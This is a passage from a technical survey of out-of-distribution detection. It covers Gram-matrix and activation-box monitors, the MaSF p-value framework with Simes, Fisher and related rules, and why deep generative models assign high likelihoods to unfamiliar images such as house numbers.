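They used every whole-number order p from 1 to 10. Suppose one pair of channels has a product of 0.02 at each of 100 positions, and another pair has a product of 2 at one position and 0 elsewhere. At order 1, both pairs have a Gram matrix entry of 2. At order 10, the first pair's entry is 0.03 and the second's is still 2. If no activation is negative, each entry approaches the largest product at any single position as p grows. On the diagonal, this is the square of the channel's maximum, so the high orders largely record channel maxima.

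The detector then needs a normal range for every entry. For each class, it records the lowest and highest value of the entry among the training images that the network assigns to that class. For a new input, it looks up the ranges of the predicted class and gives each entry v a deviation:

- δ(v) = 0 if v lies within the range,
- δ(v) = (min − v) / |min| if v is below it,
- δ(v) = (v − max) / |max| if v is above it.

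In the example, suppose the shared entry lay between 0.5 and 1.6 for the training images. The new value of 2 is 0.4 above the maximum, so its deviation is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. If activations are never negative, an entry below its range adds at most 1 to the score, while an entry above its range can add any amount, so the score responds mainly to values above the range.

The layer score δ_ℓ(x) is the sum of these deviations over all the entries and orders at layer ℓ. Layers with more channels have more entries and tend to have larger scores. To put the layers on one scale, the detector divides each layer score by its average E_ℓ over typical images that did not help to set the ranges:

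Δ(x) = δ₁(x)/E₁ + δ₂(x)/E₂ + … + δ_L(x)/E_L.

Suppose an input has a deviation of 30 at one layer and 4 at another, and typical images average 20 and 1 at those layers. Dividing each deviation by its layer's average gives a total of 1.5 + 4 = 5.5, most of it from the second layer. Sastry and Oore could not compute the averages from the training images, which define the ranges and so have deviations of zero. They used a random tenth of the typical test images instead.

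The Gram matrix for a layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries at each order, or 1.3 million over ten orders, and each entry needs a range for every class. Sastry and Oore found that recording ranges for the 512 row totals instead changed the results by less than 0.5%, so they used row totals in their experiments.

### What the Gram method caught and missed

Sastry and Oore tested 24 combinations of network, training data and unusual data. They measured the share of unusual images caught when the threshold accepts 95% of typical ones. Their method was the best in 15 combinations, on a par with the best in six and second in three. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector had the advantage of tuning on samples of the unusual data. These are some of the results for the ResNet, with two near pairings added at the end:

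| Training data | Unusual data | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 50.5% | 70.3% | 87.8% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 41.0% | 67.9% | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 20.3% | 62.7% | 91.9% | 80.8% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 79.8% | 98.4% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 33.3% | 42.0% | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 19.1% | 18.7% | 20.2% | 12.2% |

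The ten-percentage-point lead in the first row may be overstated. Lee and colleagues reported that their Mahalanobis detector caught 96.4% of the house numbers in this pairing, which would cut the lead to about one point. Both papers report the same AUROC for the detector, 99.1%, so only the share caught differs.

The results also depended on how the images were prepared. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Gram method detected 96.6% of scenes shrunk to the size of CIFAR images, but only 64.8% of scenes cropped to that size. The Mahalanobis detector's rate fell from 90.9% to 64.8%. Shrinking a photograph alters its fine texture, so both methods may have been partly detecting the resizing rather than the unfamiliar subjects.

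Sastry and Oore acknowledged that their method does poorly on near outliers. In the last two rows of the table, it did slightly worse than the softmax probability, which ignores the inner layers. They described the ranges as too coarse for such cases. They also tried using the mean and variance of each value instead, which distinguishes values inside the range, but this did not solve the problem. Over the four near combinations, the method detected between 11% and 33% of the outliers with ranges, and between 16% and 27% with means and variances.

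Adding the softmax probability to the Gram score helped with some near outliers. Sastry and Oore tried this on a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure, which teaches a network to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes for outliers. The Gram score alone detected 38.9% of CIFAR-100 images, and the softmax probability alone detected 73.9%. The combination detected 72.9%, as well as at least 98.6% of each of six far sets. However, outlier exposure requires unusual examples for training, so the combined method loses the advantage of not needing them. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, the combination detected only 16.5% of CIFAR-10 images.

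Sastry and Oore changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered, and averaged the results over the 24 combinations. The full method detected 95.7% of the unusual images. It detected 90.4% without the division by E_ℓ, and 89.9% with means and variances in place of ranges. With only the diagonal of each matrix, which describes each channel separately, it detected 95.4%, so the information about which channels are active together added only 0.3 percentage points.

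Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, also found that the ranges mattered more than the matrix. Their simplified version of the method, which used only order 1, ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile and a different rule for combining layers, caught 89.3% of unusual images on average. Replacing the row totals with the maximum of each channel raised this to 91.7%. Keeping the row totals but not measuring deviations from a range lowered it to 54.6%. The better statistic varied between data sets, however. With a ResNet trained on house numbers, the row totals caught 95.8% of CIFAR-10 images and the maxima caught 82.2%.

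### Boxes around activations

The ranges in the Gram method form a box for each class. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling used such boxes more directly in *Outside the Box* (2019). For each class, their monitor clusters the training outputs of selected layers and draws a box around each cluster. It raises a warning if a new input's outputs lie outside all the boxes for the predicted class.

The clusters make the boxes tighter. If a class contains two separate groups of images, using a box for each group leaves out the empty space between them, which a single box would cover. The Gram method has only one range per entry and class, so it treats a value in such a gap as normal.

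A strict box also causes false alarms when a layer has many channels. A new value has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside the range of n earlier values from the same source. With 5,000 training images per class, as in CIFAR-10, this chance is 0.04% per channel. If a layer has 512 channels that vary independently, a typical image has a 19% chance of falling outside the box in at least one of them. With 500 images per class, as in CIFAR-100, that chance is 87%. Real channels do not vary independently, which lowers these figures, and a developer can lower them further by enlarging the boxes.

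The Gram method adds up deviations instead of raising an alarm at the first one, so a typical image that slightly exceeds a few ranges has a small total. The threshold on the total sets the false-alarm rate, however many values the detector checks.

### Channel maxima, Simes and Fisher

Haroush and colleagues calculated a p-value for each channel, which is the fraction of typical inputs whose activity there is at least as extreme as the new input's. If only 2% of typical inputs are that extreme, the p-value is 0.02. P-values put every channel and layer on the same scale, so the detector does not need to learn weights from unusual examples.

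The Max-Simes-Fisher (MaSF) detector first takes the maximum activation of each channel and compares it with that channel's maxima on training images of the predicted class. It assigns a low p-value if the maximum is unusually high or low.

Simes's rule then combines the p-values of a layer's m channels. It sorts them from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th by m/i, and takes the smallest result. For four channels with p-values of 0.01, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, the products are 0.04, 0.40, 0.67 and 0.80, so the layer's p-value is 0.04. The multiplication accounts for the number of channels, because a layer with many channels will often have one with a low p-value by chance.

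Fisher's rule combines the layers. It adds up the logarithms of their p-values:

T = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_m).

If the other two layers of the network have p-values of 0.20 and 0.50, then T = −2 (ln 0.04 + ln 0.20 + ln 0.50) = 11.04. If the layers are independent, T follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, here six. For three layers, the combined p-value has a simple formula. Let k be the product of the p-values, here 0.004, and let L be −ln k, here 5.52. The combined p-value is

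k (1 + L + L²/2) = 0.004 × 21.8 = 0.087.

About 9% of typical inputs would look at least this unusual across the three layers, so the test would not flag this input at the usual 5% level.

Simes's rule is better than Fisher's at finding one very unusual value, but worse at finding many slightly unusual ones. Suppose one of ten independent p-values is 0.001 and the other nine are 0.5. Simes's rule gives a combined p-value of 0.01, and Fisher's gives 0.16. If all ten are 0.15, Simes's rule gives 0.15 and Fisher's gives 0.009.

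Haroush and colleagues tried eight combinations of these rules with channel maxima or means. The best combination used maxima, with Simes's rule within layers and Fisher's across them, and detected 96.4% of unusual images on average. The same rules applied to means detected 91.1%, and the worst combination detected 80.1%. This suggests that unusual images tend to affect only a few channels in each layer, but in many layers. It could also mean that the channels are strongly correlated, which would make Fisher's rule less useful within a layer.

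The comparison of MaSF with other detectors covered 18 combinations of network, training data and unusual data. None of the detectors used real unusual images for tuning, although the Mahalanobis detector used adversarial images.

| Detector | Average caught | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 46.8% | 15.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 86.2% | 41.9% |
| Gram | 94.9% | 80.4% |
| MaSF | 96.4% | 83.7% |

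MaSF learned nothing from unusual images, but Haroush and colleagues chose its design by comparing the eight versions on these same test sets, which gives it a small advantage over the Gram method. The next-best versions caught 95.3%, still slightly more than the Gram method, but the gap is much smaller than the differences between individual tests.

MaSF is much faster than the Gram method. MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, took 12.4 milliseconds per image. Computing the MaSF statistics added 11.6 milliseconds, not counting the time to look up p-values, while the Gram statistics added 393.6. Using a random tenth of the channels lowered MaSF's average only from 96.4% to 95.2%.

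Haroush and colleagues also applied the p-value approach to the Mahalanobis distance. They converted the distance at each layer into a p-value and combined the layers with Fisher's rule, which removed the need for fitted weights and for the perturbation. The average share of unusual inputs caught rose from 83.9% to 86.7%, but the evidence for an improvement is weak because the original detector caught 86.2% in their main comparison. Some cases also got much worse. For example, with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house numbers caught fell from 66.5% to 22.9%.

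Like the Gram method, MaSF is weak on near outliers. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it caught 5.7% of CIFAR-10 images, hardly more than the 5% of typical images that it flagged by mistake. The softmax probability caught 17.6%. But with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the softmax probability missed every image of random noise, while MaSF and the Gram method caught them all.

When the final layer's share of the weight in Fisher's rule was raised to a quarter, MaSF still caught fewer near outliers than the softmax (23.2% against 27.6% on average), and its average on far outliers fell to 94.2%. A developer would also need examples of near outliers to choose the weight well.

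### The false-alarm guarantee

Haroush and colleagues designed their framework to limit false alarms to a rate chosen in advance. It compares the input's Fisher statistic with those of typical images not used to train the network. As with Papernot and McDaniel's credibility score, a new typical input from the same source will be among the most extreme 5% at most 5% of the time.

The guarantee depends on comparing the input with images of its true class, which the detector does not know. One solution is to compute a p-value for every class and flag the input only if the largest is at most the chosen level α. Since the true class is one of those checked, the false-alarm rate cannot exceed α. However, the detector misses an unusual input if it looks typical of at least one class.

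MaSF uses only the predicted class, which weakens the guarantee. If the network misclassifies a typical input, the detector compares it with the wrong class and may flag it. The false-alarm rate is then at most

α × (accuracy) + (1 − accuracy).

For α = 5%, the limit is 9.75% for a network with 95% accuracy and 24% for one with 80% accuracy. This is the worst case, in which the detector flags every typical input that the network misclassifies. Such alarms may be useful, because they draw attention to wrong answers.

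The guarantee does not apply to the main results. To match the other detectors, Haroush and colleagues estimated every distribution from the network's training images and set the threshold on typical test images. They then repeated the test on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, using 800 separate images per class for the final comparison. MaSF caught an average of 98.1% of unusual inputs over 12 combinations, the same as without the separate images. They left out CIFAR-100 because it has too few images per class to spare.

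A shortage of images also limits how low the false-alarm rate can go. With n separate images of a class, the smallest p-value the comparison can give is 1/(n + 1). A team that can accept false alarms on only 0.1% of typical inputs therefore needs at least 999 such images per class.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that flagged 5% of all inputs at random would also satisfy it, but would catch only 5% of the unusual ones. The guarantee also no longer holds if typical inputs change over time, because they then don't come from the same source as the separate images.

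### Correlated layers

The chi-squared calculation for Fisher's rule assumes that layers are independent, but each layer of a network computes its output from earlier ones. An input that looks slightly odd at one layer will often look slightly odd at the next for the same reason, and Fisher's rule counts this as further evidence.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that three layers always have the same p-value, and that for some input it is 0.10. Together the layers provide no more information than one of them, so the combined p-value should also be 0.10. Fisher's rule instead gives T = 13.8, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.03 under the chi-squared distribution. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of typical inputs, the detector would flag 12% of them, or 27% if there were 30 identical layers.

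Haroush and colleagues avoid these extra false alarms by measuring how T varies over typical images, which includes the effect of any correlation, instead of using the chi-squared distribution. They say this step makes their p-values valid, and they criticise Raghuram and colleagues' *Detecting anomalous inputs to DNN classifiers by joint statistical testing at the layers* (2020) for combining p-values from the layers while ignoring the dependence between them.

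Correlation between layers still makes unusual inputs harder to detect, because it makes T vary more among typical inputs. With 30 independent layers, T has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 11. If the layers are identical, the mean stays the same but the standard deviation rises to 60, so an unusual input has to raise T much further to stand out. Haroush and colleagues found correlations even between distant layers in a DenseNet, while the correlations in a ResNet faded quickly with distance. They suggest this is why the Gram method did slightly better than MaSF on the DenseNet. They tried sorting the layers into groups with low correlation, using Fisher's rule within each group and Simes's rule across the groups, but this helped only slightly.

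Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, returned to the problem with a framework called MLOD. It accepts any layer score, such as the distance to the nearest training examples, and converts it into a p-value using typical validation images. Li and colleagues start from the simplest way to combine layers, which is to flag an input if any layer does. If each of m independent layers flags a share α of typical inputs, the share flagged by at least one is

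1 − (1 − α)^m.

For α = 5%, this is 19% with four layers, 40% with ten and 92% with 50.

They tested five rules that are meant to keep the false-alarm rate at α. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule sorts the p-values and flags the input if, for some k, the k-th smallest is at most αk/m. It flags the same inputs as Simes's rule. The Benjamini-Yekutieli rule divides these limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which controls false alarms however the layers depend on one another. The Cauchy combination test converts each p-value with a tangent function and averages the results, which makes small p-values less sensitive to correlation. The other two are Fisher's rule and an adaptive version of the Benjamini-Hochberg rule.

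For layer p-values of 0.04, 0.20 and 0.50, four of the rules give these combined values:

| Rule | Combined p-value |
|---|---|
| Fisher, assuming independence | 0.087 |
| Cauchy | 0.099 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg (Simes) | 0.12 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 0.22 |

As Li and colleagues define it, the adaptive rule always gives the same result as the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg rule, although it estimates how many layers look normal in order to be more sensitive. It accepts every input that the ordinary rule accepts, and for the rest it only loosens the criteria for rejection, which those inputs already meet.

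Fisher's rule generally performed best. With a nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average FPR95 over five unusual data sets from 24.09% for the last layer alone to 7.47%. The size of this gain is uncertain because Li and colleagues describe taking the threshold from the chi-squared distribution, although they expect the layers to be highly correlated. When layers are positively correlated, such a threshold flags more than 5% of typical images, which alone would reduce the share of unusual images that the detector accepts. Setting the threshold from the measured values of T, as Haroush and colleagues do, would remove this uncertainty without requiring unusual examples.

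## 2018 to 2021: why a generative model's likelihood misjudges unusual images

The Gram method and MaSF need no unusual examples, but they need a classifier and labelled training data. Generative models, which learn to produce images like those in their training set, seemed to offer a simpler detector that needs no labels. Many of them can compute a likelihood for any image, which indicates how well the image fits what the model has learned. Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 that a system should reject inputs with a low likelihood, because its training data contained few similar examples.

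### What the likelihood measures

The likelihood of an image is the model's probability density at that image. Multiplying this density by the volume of a small region around the image gives the probability that the model generates an image in that region. Training raises the average log density of the training images. Because the total probability must remain 1, a higher density in one place means a lower density elsewhere, so researchers expected images unlike the training data to have low densities.

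Three kinds of model matter here. PixelCNN is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each colour value from the values before it and adds up the log probabilities of the true values. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, which gives an approximate likelihood. Glow is a flow, a reversible function f that turns an image x into an equal number of latent values. These are meant to follow a standard Gaussian distribution with density p_z. The log-likelihood is then

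log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The second term, called the volume term, measures how much f stretches or compresses the space around x.

Researchers usually report the likelihood in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / d, where d is the number of values in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072.

### Higher likelihoods for house numbers

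In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether deep generative models give low likelihoods to unfamiliar images. They trained the generative model Glow on one data set and computed its likelihoods for test images from that set and from another.

| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
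| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

In both cases, the unfamiliar images had the higher likelihood. The gap of 1.075 bits between CIFAR-10 and house numbers is about 3,300 bits over a whole image, so the density at a typical house number is around 2³³⁰⁰ times higher. In the histograms, the whole set of house numbers had shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few extreme images could not explain the result. PixelCNN and a VAE gave the same result, and Glow models trained on faces or on ImageNet also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than their own training data. A Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods.

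Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term, which was much higher for images of house numbers. They built a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image, but house numbers still had the higher likelihood.

They then traced the effect to variance. Suppose a model is a standard Gaussian in one dimension, so its log density is a constant minus x²/2. Data with mean 0 and variance v have an average log density of that constant minus v/2. Data with variance 0.25 therefore score higher on average than data with variance 1, even though the model fits the second group exactly. For many dimensions, if two data sets q and p have the same mean, the difference in their average log-likelihood is approximately

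½ Tr[H (Σ_q − Σ_p)],

where Σ_q and Σ_p are their covariance matrices and H contains the second derivatives of the log density at the mean. Near a peak the log density curves downwards, so the data with less variance score higher. House numbers have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 images and less variance in all three colours. For the constant-volume Glow, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the model's weights. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which lowers the variance, raised the likelihood of both data sets. The approximation is only accurate near the mean, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

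### Backgrounds and complexity

Two papers from 2019 argued that simple properties of the input dominate the likelihood. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on the genomes of known bacteria and tried to recognise sequences from bacteria discovered later. The likelihood gave an AUROC of only 62.6%. It depended heavily on the share of the DNA letters G and C in a sequence, which varies widely among bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether a sequence contains the patterns of a known class.

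Their remedy treats an input as a background plus meaningful content. They train a second model on copies of the training data in which they have replaced some of the letters or pixel values at random, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys most of the content but leaves the background statistics. The score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the density under the second model. If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels out. Ren and colleagues chose the replacement rate using unusual data from a different source than the test data, so the detector is outlier-calibrated, although they report that simulated outliers can also serve.

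Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blamed complexity more generally. They took images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler. They also measured complexity by compressing images without loss and counting the bits per dimension, L(x). For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between L(x) and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 across twelve data sets. Their score subtracts the complexity:

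S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x).

Suppose a typical image takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.0 with the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.3. Subtracting the compressor's figure from the model's gives scores of −0.5 for the typical image and 0.1 for the house number, so the house number looks more unusual despite its higher likelihood. The score is a likelihood ratio in which the compressor serves as a general model of all images.

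The table gives AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The first two scores flag images with a low likelihood or a large compressed size. The "two-sided" score flags images whose likelihood is far above or below the average.

| Unusual images | Low likelihood | Large size | Two-sided | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 2.4% | 0.0% | 96.3% | 100% |
| House numbers | 8.3% | 7.7% | 84.5% | 95.0% |
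| Faces | 62.1% | 41.4% | 45.8% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 48.3% | 57.6% | 73.6% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On house numbers, the likelihood did only slightly better than the size of a compressed file, and both did far worse than guessing. Subtracting one from the other helped in every row except random noise, which the likelihood alone separated perfectly. The CIFAR-100 result is weaker than it looks because Serrà and colleagues compared unusual images with the model's training images. CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 61.8% in that comparison, so part of CIFAR-100's 73.6% reflects only that the model had not seen the images before.

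The score has no settings to tune, but its performance depends on the compressor. For Glow trained on clothing, the AUROC for handwritten digits was 99.7% with the modern compressor FLIF and 49.3% with JPEG2000. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that methods trained on altered copies of the input also fail on some data sets. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also influences likelihood in diffusion models, a newer kind of model that generates images by removing noise in steps.

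### High density and the typical set

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed that likelihood misjudges unusual images because a model can assign high density to an image it would almost never generate. Such an image lies outside the typical set, the region where nearly all samples of a distribution fall.

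A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at zero, but samples practically never fall near zero because there is so little volume there. The squared distance of a sample from zero is the sum of 3,072 squared values, each with an average of 1, so samples lie about √3,072 = 55.4 from zero, and about 95% of them lie between 54.0 and 56.8. The density at zero is e¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁶⁶⁷, times the density at a distance of 55.4. However, a ball of half that radius has only 1/2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵, of the volume of the full ball. Even if the whole smaller ball had the density found at its centre, the loss of volume would far outweigh the gain in density.

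Image models can also assign high density to images that don't appear among their samples. Nalisnick and colleagues found that an all-black image had the highest density of any input they tried on a model they trained on clothing images, but they never saw the model generate one. Likewise, samples from the CIFAR-10 model never looked like house numbers.

The typicality test therefore flags inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. For a batch of M inputs, it computes

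| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |,

where H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues estimate H from the training images. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches of M typical images that the model did not train on, compute the same difference for each, and take the value that 99% of the batches stay below. The test needs no unusual examples. For a single input and the Gaussian above, it amounts to checking whether the distance from zero is close to 55.4.

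These are the shares of batches flagged when every image in a batch is unusual. The false-alarm rate was at most 2% throughout.

| Glow trained on | Unusual images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

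Larger batches help because averaging reduces random variation. Suppose the log-likelihoods of typical images have a standard deviation of 1, and those of unusual images have the same standard deviation but a mean 1.5 higher. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detects 14% of single unusual images. With batches of ten, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.32 while the difference in means stays at 1.5, so the test detects 98% of the unusual batches.

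This gain depends on all the images in a batch being the same kind. If only one of the ten is unusual, the average shifts by 0.15 and the test flags about 2% of such batches, hardly more than the false-alarm rate. Batch tests therefore work better when the source of the images has changed, such as a camera with a new setting, than when unusual inputs appear only occasionally.

For single images, the two-sided score from Serrà and colleagues' table is close to a typicality test. It turned the AUROC for house numbers from 8.3% into 84.5%, but did worse than chance on faces. (They also list an AUROC of 0.420 for the typicality test on house numbers, which appears to be the share of batches of two flagged in the table above.)

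The test fails whenever typical and unusual images have similar likelihoods. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. With Glow trained on faces, CIFAR images had an average likelihood closer to that of the training data than new faces did, so no threshold could reliably separate the two kinds of image.

### Dependence within a single image

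A flow offers another way to test typicality, using the distance of the latent values f(x) from zero. If the 3,072 values follow a standard Gaussian, this distance should be about √3,072, or 55.4. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this test in 2019 with the CIFAR-10 model and caught only 35% of batches of 25 house-number images. Distance measures only the overall size of the latent values. A sequence that alternates between 1 and −1 lies exactly √3,072 from zero and passes the test, although such a regular pattern would be practically impossible in a random sample.

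Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, tested for such patterns. They treat an image as a sequence of values and predict each one from those before it. Subtracting the predictions leaves a sequence of residuals T₁ to T_d, scaled to have a variance of 1. For typical images, the residuals should be white noise, which means that they are uncorrelated with one another. On an unusual image the predictions miss some of the structure, so the residuals remain correlated. The test statistic is

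Q = d (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_L²),

where ρ_l is the average product of residuals l places apart. If the residuals are independent, Q is usually close to L. In the alternating sequence, neighbouring values have a correlation of −1, which alone adds 3,072 to Q. A single image supplies thousands of residuals, so the test does not need a batch. For photographs, Wang and colleagues used only the correlations between values directly above one another, because most other correlations add noise.

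They obtained residuals from PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, and from a plain Gaussian distribution fitted to the pixels, which predicts each value by a weighted sum of earlier ones. These are AUROCs for single images with CIFAR-10 as the training data:

| Model | Score | Faces | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | Low likelihood | 88% | 16% |
| PixelCNN++ | Two-sided likelihood | 77% | 69% |
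| PixelCNN++ | Compressor ratio | 86% | 86% |
| PixelCNN++ | White noise | 97% | 83% |
| Plain Gaussian | Low likelihood | 77% | 2% |
| Plain Gaussian | Two-sided likelihood | 69% | 76% |
| Plain Gaussian | White noise | 67% | 95% |

The white-noise test had the best average rank over six pairs of data sets, but it did not rank first on every pair. With a similar model trained on Tiny ImageNet, it reached 62% on house numbers, while the two-sided likelihood reached 93%.

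The likelihood failure also occurs with the plain Gaussian, so it does not require a deep network. The white-noise test succeeds with the Gaussian too, which shows that the benchmark is easy, since simple correlations between pixels are enough to detect house numbers. Wang and colleagues therefore built a harder benchmark from CIFAR-100 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10. On it, the white-noise test reached only 58% with PixelCNN++ and 60% with the Gaussian. The test reached 84% when they subtracted a VAE's reconstruction from each image and fitted the linear predictor to what remained. On generated images with smaller differences in subject, the test no longer consistently beat the others.

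### Errors in the model

Under the typical-set explanation, a good model might give house numbers a high density. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) instead attributes the high density to an error in the model. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) summarises their reasoning: if no image could come from both CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, the true CIFAR-10 distribution has zero density at every house number, so any high density the model assigns there must be an estimation error.

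Le Lan and Dinh question whether the two distributions are entirely separate, since adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images would give every possible image a density above zero. That weakens the strict argument, but the density can still be extremely small, so their objection does not show that an accurate model would assign a higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

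Random estimation errors that differ between training runs do not explain the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models in 2018 and found almost the same gap, though models of the same design could still share an error. Choi, Jang and Alemi had proposed lowering an image's score when separately trained models disagree about it, and reported an AUROC of 100% on house numbers, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce their performance. The plain Gaussian's failure does not settle whether estimation errors are to blame either, because a Gaussian is a poor model of photographs.

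Wang and colleagues examined estimation errors directly by creating data with a known distribution. They generated 80,000 images from a VAE and used them to train PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model, which learns a density without first fixing its total probability at 1. To create outliers, they set half of the VAE's latent code to zero before generating each image. This moves the code towards the centre of its distribution, so the outliers should have a higher density than ordinary images, and the VAE's estimates confirmed this. Both trained models assigned higher densities to the outliers, but the energy-based model separated them from ordinary images much less than it should have.

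Some energy-based models give house numbers a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, which had seemed to show that these models were better. The experiment suggests that their design may give outliers a lower likelihood even where the outliers' true density is higher. It also shows that a high likelihood for an outlier can be correct.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect model would not solve the problem, because a density depends on how the data are recorded. If a reversible function f changes the coordinates, the new density is

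p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

Storing pixel values on a different scale can change their probability density even though the images stay the same. Stretching a range of values lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density. Suppose a pixel's brightness is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so a dark pixel at 0.04 and a bright one at 0.64 have the same density. If a camera stores the square root of the brightness, the densities become 0.4 and 1.6, and the dark pixel looks more unusual. If it stores the square, they become 12.5 and 0.78, and the bright pixel looks more unusual.

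Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give the points of almost any distribution any positive densities, provided the densities vary continuously and do not approach zero. One such change makes the density the same everywhere, so neither low density nor a typicality test can single out any point. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a typical point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution exactly Gaussian, so requiring the data to follow a standard distribution does not solve the problem. A flow with perfectly Gaussian latent values could therefore still give an unusual image typical latent values.

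They also give an example with ordinary colour values. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black spread over a cube with a volume of 1,000, while about one in 1,000 is white and falls within a cube with a volume of 1. Both groups have a density of about 0.001, so a density threshold treats the white pixels as normal, although they are the ones a viewer would notice.

The theorem shows that likelihood can't guarantee detection of unusual images, but it doesn't explain why house numbers in particular have high likelihoods. Real images use a few standard formats, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that engineers rarely choose a format to mislead a detector. The argument also applies to densities calculated from a network's learned features, so activations can be better coordinates than pixels, but they don't guarantee detection either.

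A ratio of two densities does not have this weakness, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. This gives the methods of Ren and Serrà a firmer basis than the likelihood alone, but they still have to choose the second distribution, which amounts to guessing what unusual inputs look like. The ratio can fail when the guess is wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests with generated images, the outliers were slightly more complex than the typical images, and the compressor ratio computed with an autoregressive model could not tell them apart. Le Lan and Dinh report a more general result from Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, who showed that no test can beat chance without assuming something about the outliers, so even a detector that needs no examples of unusual inputs must make assumptions about them.

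### Information lost in the total

PixelCNN computes a colour image's log-likelihood by adding 3,072 terms, and very different sets of terms can have the same total. In Nalisnick and colleagues' 2019 experiments, a PixelCNN trained on clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing. The typicality test flagged only 1% of letter batches, even with 25 images in each. Another test on the same model flagged every batch of ten by comparing images with a Fisher kernel, which uses the gradients of the log-likelihood (how it would change if the model's weights changed). On handwritten digits, the typicality test flagged every batch of ten and the gradient-based test flagged 27%, so the gradients provide different evidence and cannot simply replace the likelihood.

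Adding the two terms of Glow's likelihood together also loses information. The latent term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, as expected for unfamiliar inputs, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed it. Later detectors keep such quantities separate, for example by measuring the size of the gradients or the likelihood at each scale of the image.

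## 2020 to 2026: scores read from inside image generators

From 2020, researchers measured the separate parts of a generator's likelihood, or other intermediate quantities it computes, instead of relying on the total. The detectors built on these measurements can all score a single image, whereas the typicality test works well only on batches. The detectors differ in whether their designers used unusual images to choose the settings.

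### The likelihood at each scale

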